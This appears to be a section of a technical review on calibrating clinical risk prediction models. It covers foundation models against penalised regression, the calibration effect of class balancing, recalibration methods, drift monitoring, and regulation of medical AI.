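Ebrahim's simulation, which also produced the detection rates for calibration tests given earlier, examined whether some very complex models can work with fewer patients. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained on millions of simulated data tables. A hospital supplies its own patients' data as a prompt, and the network returns a risk for each new patient without fitting any coefficients. Ebrahim compared three of them (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with a logistic regression that uses Firth's penalty and the adjusted intercept.

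The 48 core scenarios combine event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% with development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. Eight predictors determine each patient's true risk in one of four ways. In the simplest, their effects add up on the log-odds scale, as the regression assumes. The others involve curved effects, interactions between predictors, or a different formula for turning the sum into a risk. Ten more scenarios add complications such as 22 useless predictors.

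In small samples, the Firth regression gave risks that were too extreme. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, its median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75. With a 3% event rate, or about six events, the median was 0.53 in the simplest scenario. TabPFN-3.5 gave risks that were slightly too moderate, with median slopes from 1.02 to 1.19 for samples of 200 and 500 patients at the 10% event rate.

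Each foundation model's slope was about as close to 1 as the regression's in 36 or 37 of the 48 scenarios. It was closer in four, all with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, and the remaining results were inconclusive. "About as close" meant within a margin of roughly 10%, which is lenient, like the ICI margin discussed earlier. Slopes of 0.80 and 0.87 could count as equivalent. The foundation models therefore had no large advantage in most scenarios, but they may have had a moderate one.

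Ebrahim also tested a generalised additive model, a regression that fits a smooth curve to each continuous predictor. With 200 patients, it was worse calibrated than the Firth regression, with a true ICI of 0.043 to 0.053 compared with 0.018 to 0.040. The foundation models are far more complex but did not have this problem, probably because they had learned what plausible patterns look like before seeing any of the 200 patients, while the additive model had to learn its curves from those patients alone. Overfitting depends on how much a model has to learn from the local sample, not on its total size.

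### How many patients are enough

Even 3,000 patients were often too few to develop a weakly calibrated model. Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1, its calibration intercept was within 0.1 of zero, and its average prediction was within one percentage point of the true average (0.3 points at the 3% event rate). The table shows how often a development sample of 3,000 met these criteria.

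| Event rate | Firth regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% of samples | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

The aim was to find a sample size at which at least 80% of samples would succeed. No model reached 80% at either of the two lower event rates, at any sample size. The regression failed even in the scenarios where its formula was exactly right, so a wrong formula cannot fully explain the failures.

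Part of the problem is that the event rate is uncertain. A sample of 3,000 patients with a true event rate of 3% will have about 90 events, and the observed rate will differ from the true one by more than 0.3 percentage points about a third of the time. A model whose average prediction matches the observed rate will then miss the target. No algorithm can avoid this without outside information about the event rate.

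The sample-size formula described earlier gives much smaller sizes, between 323 and 1,845 patients in the core scenarios. Its target here is an average calibration slope of 0.9, the lower limit of Ebrahim's acceptable range, so many models developed on samples of the recommended size will have slopes below that range. But Ebrahim's standard is strict, and a model that narrowly fails it may still be useful.

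### Random designs and real patients

Because a simulation's results depend on the scenarios chosen, Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with event rates from 2% to 40%, samples of 150 to 4,000 patients, and 4 to 30 predictors. Each design had only one sample, so Ebrahim fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate where the methods differed.

The foundation models looked better here than in the core scenarios. Their true ICI was more than 0.01 lower than the Firth regression's in 25% of designs for TabICLv2 and 38% for Mitra-v2, with TabPFN-3.5 in between. It was never more than 0.01 higher. Their slopes were clearly closer to 1 than the regression's in 55% to 63% of designs and clearly further from 1 in 4% to 5%. Most of the gains in ICI came in small samples with many predictors, where a regression must estimate the most coefficients from the fewest events.

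The results from the two parts of the simulation agree poorly. The statistical model correctly predicted the results of only 12 to 15 of the 48 core scenarios, depending on the foundation model. It also predicted that the foundation models would do slightly worse with 3,000 patients, by an average of 0.006 to 0.012 in ICI, but the core scenarios did not show this. The finding of "worse in none" is also less reassuring when events are rare, because 0.01 is then a wide margin. Still, the paper's title, which describes these models as "not a shortcut", is too dismissive for a hospital with 200 patients and 25 predictors, though it is about right for one with thousands of patients and a handful of predictors.

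Four clinical data sets gave similar results for small samples. For death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's ICI was 0.024 lower than the regression's with 200 development patients, but only 0.0005 lower with 3,000. In patients with severe bleeding after an injury, every model's predicted risks were still too extreme with 3,000 development patients, and the median calibration slopes were between 0.70 and 0.85.

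When the event rate differed between the development patients and the test patients, every model was miscalibrated. In one comparison, 80% of stroke patients in the development data died or needed help with daily life, compared with 55% in the test data, a difference of 1.19 on the log-odds scale. The models' median calibration intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5. In a comparison of sepsis patients, the death rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, a difference of 1.52, and the intercepts were between 1.2 and 1.5. The models' predictions still reflected the old event rate, and neither a more complex model nor a larger sample prevented this.

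### One setting in TabICLv2

TabICLv2's poor results with 3,000 patients come largely from a single number that its developers chose. Like a language model, it produces a logit for each possible answer, and it divides the logits by a number called the softmax temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. With two possible outcomes,

log-odds of the event = (ℓ_event − ℓ_no event) / T

The default temperature T is 1 in TabPFN-3.5, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0.9 in TabICLv2, which multiplies every patient's log-odds by 1.11. A predicted risk of 50% stays the same, but 10% becomes 8.0% and 3% becomes 2.1%. If the predictions were perfectly calibrated before this step, their calibration slope would become 0.9. When the event is rare, nearly all patients have predicted risks below 50%, so the average prediction also falls.

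The simulation matches this closely. TabICLv2's median slope settled near 0.9 as samples grew. With 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3%, its average prediction was between 2.3% and 2.4%. When Ebrahim reset its temperature, T, to 1 at the 10% event rate, the share of 3,000-patient samples that gave a weakly calibrated model rose from 8–13% to 62–71%, about the same as for the other methods. Changing TabPFN-3.5's temperature to 0.9 made its average predictions worse. Comparing the two models at their standard settings would therefore mostly measure the effect of temperature rather than differences between the networks.

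### Class-imbalance correction

Models of rare events seldom predict a risk above 50%, so a program that flags patients above that level will flag almost nobody. Many developers respond by balancing the training data. They may discard some patients without the event (undersampling), copy patients who had it (oversampling), or create artificial patients by interpolating between real ones who had it (SMOTE).

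As noted earlier, balanced samples make predicted risks too high. The size of the shift follows from simple counting. Take all the patients who share the same predictor values, and suppose that A of them have the event and B do not, so their odds are A/B. If developers keep every patient with the event but only a fraction f of the others, the odds in the training data become

A/(fB) = (1/f) × (A/B)

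The log-odds rise by −ln f, and the rise is the same for all patients. To get equal numbers from data with an event rate of π, developers must choose f = π/(1 − π), so the rise is

ln((1 − π)/π)

Copying each patient who had the event until there are 1/f copies, or giving those patients 1/f times as much weight during training, has the same effect. At an event rate of 11.1%, balancing the classes requires an f of 1/8, which makes every patient's predicted odds eight times too high. A real risk of 5% becomes 30%, and a real risk of 11.1% becomes 50%. Patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Lowering the original model's threshold to 11.1% would flag the same patients as the balanced model does at 50%, without distorting anyone's risk.

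In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested the three methods on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, using eight kinds of model. They balanced only the training data. If the formula is right, the calibration intercept in the test data should be about −ln((1 − π)/π). The table compares this value with the reported intercepts for five of the models.

| Outcome and model | Event rate | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
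|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Diabetes in a US survey, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

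The formula is accurate to within a tenth for all three methods in the two logistic regressions, and it also works well for undersampling in the more flexible models. But for the intensive care deaths, oversampling and SMOTE produced much smaller shifts than it predicts. Boosted trees can probably separate the copied patients from the rest and assign most of the extra risk to them, so new patients receive less of it. This is a form of overfitting, and the slope fell accordingly, from 0.87 with the original data to 0.66 with oversampling. A flexible model can therefore turn a uniform error, which is easy to describe and correct, into a less regular one.

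Class balancing barely changed discrimination. Across all the models, the typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The AUROC clearly improved in only one case, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

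The pooled figures may slightly understate the damage to calibration, because the data for one outcome, cardiovascular death, had probably been balanced before the comparison began. The model that supposedly used the original data for that outcome had a calibration intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas predicting 3% for everyone would have scored about 0.03.

The random forest for low blood sugar also shows that a large sample doesn't guarantee good calibration. Its calibration slope was 0.11, even with 3.7 million blood sugar readings and no balancing, which is a sign that its predicted risks were far too extreme. Random forests commonly estimate risk as the share of trees that vote for the event, and for a rare event that share is often exactly zero. Zero has no finite log-odds, so software has to substitute a tiny number, and many of these extreme values would flatten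 the slope. The forest's Brier score was slightly better than the 0.018 from predicting the event rate for everyone, which suggests that the slope exaggerates the problem.

### Three comparisons on real patients

Studies that compare simple and complex models on patient records often change the training method or the input as well. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (Aslam, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) used English general practice records to predict emergency hospital admission within a year among people aged 65 or over. About 20% of the 570,125 people in the training data had such an admission. The paper compared a logistic regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero (LASSO), a random forest, and a neural network (TG-CNN) that takes as input the sequence of events and the time between them.

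All three models were trained with extra weight on patients who were admitted, in inverse proportion to how common they were. This weighting turns a 20% risk into 50% by the formula above, and all three models did overestimate risk at first. The team then applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's predictions and uses its output as the new risk. The table shows the results for 63,347 other patients.

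| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 0.733 | 0.817 | 0.013 | 0.132 |
| Random forest | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.009 | 0.135 |
| TG-CNN | 0.702 | 0.391 | 0.008 | 0.137 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude from the slopes that only the LASSO regression is acceptably calibrated, but the models rank in the opposite order by ECE. The two measures are hard to reconcile. By a rough calculation, a model with an AUROC of 0.70 and a slope of 0.39 should have an ECE of about 0.09 at this event rate, more than ten times the reported 0.008. Platt scaling on log-odds should also have brought the slope close to 1 in similar patients. Perhaps a few extreme predictions lowered the slope, or the slope and the ECE come from different versions of the predictions. The study is therefore weak evidence that complexity harmed calibration, though it is good evidence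 that the simplest model can rank patients best even when trained on half a million people.

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer with two simpler models, a logistic regression and boosted trees, for predicting complications over the next two years. The team trained the transformer on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 people with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. They trained the simpler models on counts of how often each test's results fell in each tenth of its range, without the order or timing. The transformer ranked patients better for six of the eight groups of outcomes, as measured by AUROC. The largest gain was for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, where its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the regression. For kidney disease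 and metastatic disease, the regression did as well as the transformer.

After Platt scaling, the calibration curves of all three models overlapped and stayed close to the diagonal. Platt scaling was essential because the transformer's scores were not designed to be probabilities. Its training gave rare diagnoses extra weight, and the score for a group of diagnoses was the highest predicted risk within it. For example, a patient with independent 10% risks of two conditions in a group has a 19% chance of at least one, but would get a score of 10%.

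The overlap rules out only large differences in calibration. The test data contained 1,579 sequences of laboratory results from 390 patients, with 21 cases of myelodysplastic syndrome. Lübberstedt and colleagues divided the predictions into ten groups, so each point on the curve for that syndrome represents about two cases. Even for deaths, with 187 cases, chance could shift a point by several percentage points. The study suggests that a model can improve ranking without worsening calibration, but it cannot show that the three models were equally well calibrated.

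In the Alzheimer's study, the complex models were better calibrated than the tree ensembles. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models trained on brain scans, genetic data and other measurements from ADNI, a North American research project. In one task, distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition, boosted trees had some of the highest AUROCs but tended to be overconfident. Two transformers, including the team's own NITROGEN, had calibration curves closer to the diagonal.

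The team then applied the same models to two other research cohorts. In the Australian AIBL cohort, AUROCs stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 and calibration remained reasonable for most models. In the American OASIS-3 cohort, AUROCs fell to between 0.69 and 0.72, and calibration worsened for every model. A different event rate cannot be the only reason, because the rate was similarly low in both new cohorts. Alzheimer's disease accounted for about 14% of the relevant scans in AIBL and about 15% in OASIS-3, compared with 42% in ADNI. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues point out that OASIS-3 recruited people at an earlier stage of disease, which may have changed what a given scan implies.

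The differences between models are less certain than the decline in OASIS-3 because the reliability curves come from only one training run per model. The team used ten runs to compare AUROCs. Lee and colleagues' benchmark showed that AUROC can differ noticeably between repeated runs of the same procedure, and calibration may vary in the same way.

### Complexity, sample size or training method

Training method can have by far the largest effect on calibration. In the coronary artery data, oversampling raised the logistic regression's Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201 and left its AUROC at 0.76. Since the ranking barely changed, nearly all of the 0.112 increase must be miscalibration. The square root of 0.112 implies a typical error of about 33 percentage points in predicted risk.

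In Ebrahim's core scenarios, the Firth regression's true ICI was between 0.018 and 0.040 with 200 patients, and between 0.006 and 0.009 with 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate. Replacing the regression with TabPFN-3.5 lowered the ICI by only 0.005 to 0.008 in the four scenarios where the gain was clear, all of which had about six events.

These figures come from different measures and different patients, so only the large gaps between them mean much. They also compare an avoidable mistake, training on data with the wrong event rate, with a real limitation, having too few events. Without that mistake, the number of events becomes the main constraint. Complexity matters mostly because a flexible model that learns everything from the local sample needs more events than a simple one. When data are plentiful, the real-patient studies show no consistent ranking of models.

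Anyone comparing a simple model with a complex one should therefore give both the same class weights, check default settings such as the temperature, and apply the same recalibration to both or to neither. Otherwise, a difference in calibration may not be due to complexity.

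## How is a miscalibrated model repaired and kept calibrated in use?

Recalibration uses local patients' outcomes to correct a model's predicted risks without retraining it. It works well for simple errors, such as predicted risks that are too high for everyone, if the hospital has enough recent outcome data. Patients, treatments and records keep changing, so hospitals also need to monitor calibration and check it again whenever the model's inputs change.

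### Intercept correction

The simplest method adds the same number to every patient's log-odds L:

new log-odds = L + a

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients at a new hospital the risks in the table. These risks add up to 90 expected events, but 158 patients have the event. Software finds the value of a that makes the two totals match. Here a is 0.69, which doubles every patient's odds.

| Patients | Original risk | Original odds | Doubled odds | Corrected risk | Expected events |
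|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 9.5% | 57 |
| 300 | 10% | 0.111 | 0.222 | 18.2% | 55 |
| 100 | 30% | 0.429 | 0.857 | 46.2% | 46 |

Multiplying the risks themselves by 158/90 would also give 158 expected events, but it would turn a risk of 60% into 105%. A hospital that knows only the average predicted risk (9.0%) and the observed rate (15.8%) can estimate the intercept correction by subtracting the log-odds of the first from the log-odds of the second. This gives 0.64, which is slightly too low. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* used an intercept correction for a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames blood vessels. Aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another, a difference of about 1.47 in log-odds, or a factor of 4.4 in the odds.

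This method estimates only one number from the data, so it needs the fewest patients. In the example, which has 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the factor that multiplies the odds is 1.7 to 2.4. With 100 patients, it would be 1.1 to 3.5.

An intercept correction does not fix predictions that have the wrong spread. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. In patients from another area, its AUROC was close to 0.90, but its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio was 0.613 and its calibration slope was 0.304. When one patient's predicted odds were ten times another's, the real odds were about twice as high. An intercept correction would fix the average by lowering every patient's predicted risk, including that of low-risk patients whose predictions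 may already be too low.

### Logistic recalibration and temperature scaling

Logistic recalibration also corrects the spread:

new log-odds = a + bL

Logistic recalibration fits the regression that measures the calibration slope and uses its output as the new prediction. A slope below 1 pulls extreme risks towards the middle. Platt scaling is the same method, although developers sometimes apply it to a model's raw score instead of its log-odds. The slope is harder to estimate than the intercept, so logistic recalibration needs more patients than adjusting the intercept alone. It also can't correct a calibration curve that bends.

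Recalibrating on very small samples can also produce odd results. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, recalibrated five models of chronic kidney disease on only 60 patients. Platt scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of one, a support vector machine, from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suggests that the model's scores and the real risks did not rise together. But the model ranked all 61 test patients perfectly, so a mistake in applying Platt scaling seems more likely.

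Temperature scaling, which is common for neural networks, estimates only T, the temperature that TabICLv2's developers fixed at 0.9:

new log-odds = L / T

Temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with the intercept a fixed at 0 and the slope b equal to 1/T. It never changes a risk of 50%, which makes it a poor choice for rare events. A temperature of 2 raises a risk of 1% to 9% and a risk of 10% to 25%. If the original predictions were too extreme but right on average, the new ones would be much too high on average. Because a risk of 50% stays fixed, temperature scaling also cannot properly correct for a different event rate.

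### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the real risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. The algorithm sorts patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups when the event rate is lower in the group with the higher predicted risk. It gives each merged group its average event rate and repeats until no such pair remains. Suppose five groups of 20 patients, from lowest to highest predicted risk, have event rates of 5%, 15%, 10%, 30% and 25%. The algorithm merges the second group with the third and the fourth with the fifth, so the new risks are 5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 27.5% and 27.5%.

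The method can follow a bend that logistic recalibration would miss, but it also follows chance patterns, so it needs the most data. It starts with single patients rather than groups of 20, and it assigns a new risk of exactly 0% to everyone ranked below the lowest-ranked patient who had the event. In a sample of 100 patients with three events, that could easily be half the patients. Merging also gives different patients the same risk, which can slightly worsen the ranking.

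### Errors that recalibration cannot repair

All four methods use only the predicted risk, so they cannot improve a poor ranking of patients. They also cannot correct opposite errors in different subgroups unless the hospital fits a separate correction for each group, as the malnutrition team in New York apparently did. Each group then needs enough events to fit its own correction.

Ebrahim used a procedure that divides a model's miscalibration into four parts: the overall level of predicted risk, the spread of the predictions, bends in the calibration curve, and differences between patients who share a predicted risk. Recalibration can correct the first three. Correcting the fourth requires a better model, for example one that allows a blood marker to affect predicted risk more in women than in men.

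A correction may also fail in patients who differ from those whose outcomes were used to fit it. Eniolade's models were built on data from 400 patients at a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had kidney disease. After the best available recalibration, their ECEs on other patients from that hospital were between 0.000 and 0.022. On 97 patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had kidney disease, the ECEs were between 0.68 and 0.76. Predicting a 100% risk for everyone in Boston would have given an ECE of 0.763, so some of the models predicted close to 100% for nearly every patient there.

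Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from India. The AUROCs fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, about the same as guessing. Recalibrating on Boston patients would therefore have given nearly everyone a risk of about 24%, which is calibrated but doesn't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The study is very small, and Eniolade presents the Boston data as a stress test rather than a proper validation.

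### How many local patients are enough

Ebrahim's simulation, which compared foundation models with a penalised regression, also tested recalibration on 100 or 500 new patients from the same simulated population. When all the models were logistically recalibrated on 500 patients, every foundation model was equivalent to the regression in every scenario where it ran. The equivalence margin was wide, as noted earlier, but the measured differences in ICI were small, from −0.0076 to 0.0023.

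Whether recalibration helped depended on how well calibrated the model already was. With a 3% event rate and 200 development patients, logistic recalibration on 500 local patients lowered the regression's true ICI from 0.0190 to 0.0084. When the development sample had 3,000 patients, the same step raised the ICI of the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 by 0.004 to 0.011. Recalibration adds chance error from the local sample, and 500 patients provide less information than the 3,000 used to develop the model.

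Results were worse with only 100 local patients, and for models developed on 500 patients, every method made calibration worse, including a plain intercept correction. At a 10% event rate, where 100 patients include about ten events, logistic recalibration raised TabPFN-3.5's ICI from 0.0153 to 0.0346. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 patients.

Recalibration helped much more in the two real-patient comparisons, described earlier, in which the event rate had changed. For death or dependence after a stroke, logistic recalibration on 500 local patients lowered the ICI from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. For deaths among sepsis patients, the ICI fell from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. Recalibration on 100 patients helped less. After recalibration, statistical tests still detected miscalibration in 37% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the outcome, though large test sets can reveal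 errors too small to matter.

Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients if the development sample was small or came from a different population, but not if it was large and came from the same population. The number of events is probably a better guide than the number of patients, because 500 patients include about 150 events at a 30% event rate and only 15 at 3%. If there are few events but the local event rate clearly differs from the development sample's, correcting only the intercept is safer.

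### Drift

Calibration can also worsen at a hospital where the model once worked well. This is called drift, and it happens because patients, treatments, tests and record-keeping change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a Polish intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020, distinguishes two forms. In level drift, everyone's risk moves up or down together, and a new intercept corrects it. In structural drift, the predictors' effects change, and developers have to re-estimate the model.

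In the Polish data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between a patient characteristic and death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. The calibration slope still stayed close to 1, and only the intercept moved. The changes in individual effects partly cancelled out. Sperrin and colleagues found a similar, fairly small error in their British heart-disease model, which began to overestimate risk in later years as the disease became less common.

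*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers trained the models on older records, recalibrated them with Platt scaling and tested them on records from later years. At one hospital, the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks. At the other, only the sepsis curve moved, and only slightly. AUROCs did not change significantly at either hospital. The table shows the results at the first hospital.

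| Outcome | Event rate, 2018 and 2021 | AUROC, 2018 and 2021 | Patients with an alert, 2018 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 14.6%, 17.6% | 0.905, 0.907 | 22.4%, 26.6% |
| Delirium | 2.2%, 2.6% | 0.976, 0.962 | 10.8%, 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 1.7%, 1.7% | 0.963, 0.956 | 11.9%, 17.2% |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model produced 45% more alerts, an increase of 53 per 1,000 patients, and nearly all the extra alerts were false. The study found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the shifts did not affect the models' clinical usefulness. That conclusion is too reassuring, because nurses would notice the extra alerts even though a statistical test could easily miss their effect on net benefit. At the hospital's alert threshold of 2.67%, a false alert counts as only 0.027 of a missed case in net benefit, so 53 of them lower it by the equivalent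 of about 1.5 missed cases per 1,000 patients.

The cause is uncertain. Observations per patient increased over the years, which may have raised predicted risks, but they also increased at the second hospital, where alerts stayed stable. The researchers suspect that coding affected calibration. They identified delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, which depend on coding habits, but identified kidney injury from laboratory-based clinical criteria. Only the kidney injury predictions stayed well calibrated at both hospitals. The study used past records rather than live alerts. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, the company that developed the models.

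A larger experiment supports the idea that definitions matter. For *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) developed 475 logistic regressions for nine outcomes, such as stroke and appendicitis, in seven databases from the United States, Germany and Japan. They then changed one thing at a time, for example by having patients enter the study at a flu vaccination instead of their first visit of the year, or by counting a heart attack only if a hospital recorded it during an inpatient stay.

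Reps and colleagues found that, within one database, changing the population or the outcome definition had little effect on AUROC but made the ratio of predicted to observed risk unstable. A stricter outcome definition, for example, can remove events without changing who is at highest risk. If it removes a quarter of events at every level of risk, previously calibrated predictions become a third too high. Moving a model to another database made both discrimination and calibration unstable. The study did not test recalibration, so it does not show how much of the error recalibration would have removed.

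### Monitoring without constant false alarms

Testing calibration regularly can detect drift, but each test can also raise a false alarm. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) simulated testing a well-calibrated model ten times at the usual 5% level, which gave at least one false alarm 21% of the time. Ten independent tests would have done so 40% of the time, but these tests overlapped because each included all the earlier patients. Using a 0.5% level for each test lowered the rate from 21% to 3%.

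The paper's method stores only four totals for each risk group: patients, observed events, expected events and the variance expected by chance. A hospital can update these totals without keeping individual records. In simulations, the method detected a calibration slope of 0.8 after 2,000 patients 99% of the time. But totals that go back to a model's launch can hide a recent change because they include years of good results, so the paper recommends restarting them each month or quarter to track drift.

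*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a test that hospitals can run as often and for as long as they like, while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from factory quality control that adds up evidence of a problem over time and signals when the total crosses a limit. The chart also helps estimate when calibration was lost, and staff can compare that date with the date of a software update or a new treatment protocol.

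These methods require data on which patients had the event. Collecting those data takes a day for death within 24 hours but a decade for 10-year risk of heart disease, although early events give some warning. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration without outcomes, using summaries of new patients' data such as their average predicted risk. It may detect an unusual group of patients or a broken data feed. But if a new drug halves the death rate among otherwise similar patients, those summaries may not change, and the method could miss the resulting miscalibration.

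*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of diabetic kidney disease, recommends setting limits in advance and responding to an alarm first with a new intercept and slope, then retraining only if that is not enough. Models may need repeated updates. Over ten years of surgical records, the surveillance system in *Emerging algorithmic bias* updated its mortality model twice, its pneumonia model four times and its readmission model six times. The updates stabilised calibration in the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. In the readmission model, they restored both calibration and accuracy.

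Retraining on a schedule is an alternative. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none. The ECE was 0.031 and the calibration intercept 0.034 with weekly retraining, compared with 0.052 and 0.321 without it. An intercept of 0.321 means the real odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted. Correcting the intercept could remove this error without retraining.

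Hospitals should check how treatment has changed before they recalibrate a model. If the model seems to overestimate risk only because it helps doctors prevent events, lowering its predictions could lead doctors to withdraw the care that was protecting patients.

### What reporting tools and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers about prediction models, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the quality of the models and the studies that test them. Both expect researchers to report calibration alongside discrimination and clinical usefulness. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, set out 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it. Several bear directly on problems described in this report's earlier sections:

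- If developers corrected for class imbalance, did they recalibrate the model or its predictions?
- Did the evaluation use data without such a correction?
- Did researchers prepare the predictors in a similar way for all participants?
- Did they assess performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit?

The questions set no maximum calibration error, and neither tool is law. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated.

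The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some risk models as medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future updates approved in advance. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Updates covered by the plan do not need a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A manufacturer could use such a plan for recalibration, and perhaps for a new input format.

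Some risk scores may now avoid FDA review. Guidance from 2022 said that software that produces a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for an exemption from the device rules. The 2026 version deletes that statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* adds that the new guidance lists a risk score as an example of software the agency will choose not to regulate, with limits on the data the score uses.

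Hospitals will also lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified health record software with such a tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including how developers tested it, how well it performs and how they will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A federal rule published in October 2026 ends this "model card" requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December. Hospitals that want calibration results from a vendor will have to ask for them, preferably in the contract.

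In the European Union, AI-enabled medical devices fall under both the medical device rules and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties cover accuracy and monitoring after sale, but the Act sets no limit on calibration error.

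### When a hospital changes its codes or record format

A hospital should treat a new set of diagnosis codes, a new tokenizer (the program that turns records into tokens) or a new text template for a language model as a model update, even if the model's coefficients stay the same. Neither the regulators nor the reporting tools prescribe a procedure for this, but the evidence above suggests the following one.

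1. **List what will change.** Staff should count how many codes and test results the new format drops, merges or moves to a different bin, and set limits for acceptable changes in risk before they see any results.

2. **Calculate old and new risks for the same past patients.** This doesn't require outcomes, so it can happen before the switch. If everyone's log-odds move by about the same amount, an intercept correction should be enough. If patients change places in the ranking, recalibration cannot restore the old order. When the new format also requires retraining, the team should retrain the old version too, because two training runs can give the same patient different risks even with identical inputs.

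3. **Check both versions against outcomes.** The team should compare O:E ratios, calibration slopes and smoothed curves, with confidence intervals for the differences. If the new codes also change how the hospital records the outcome, a model can seem miscalibrated when only the definition has changed. Death or a laboratory result is then a safer outcome than a diagnosis code.

4. **Repeat the check in subgroups.** The most important groups are patients whose codes changed, such as those with kidney disease, because a good overall average can hide errors among them.

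5. **Count the decisions that change.** The table shows a made-up example with 10,000 past patients and a treatment threshold of 10%.

| | Above 10% in new format | Below 10% in new format |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% in old format | 1,200 patients | 300 patients, 45 events |
| Below 10% in old format | 300 patients, 18 events | 8,200 patients |

Both formats select 1,500 patients, so a count of alerts would not show that the new format replaces 300 of them. The 300 patients who lose treatment have an event rate of 15%, and the 300 who gain it have a rate of 6%. The new format therefore treats 27 fewer patients who need treatment and 27 more who do not, which lowers net benefit by 3 per 1,000 patients. The hospital should find out which codes those 300 patients have in common before it switches.

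6. **Recalibrate only if necessary, and test the result on other patients.** The recalibration sample should use the new format and contain enough events. The team should also check the alert threshold again, since the malnutrition model missed many more patients when its predictions improved but its cut-offs apparently stayed the same.

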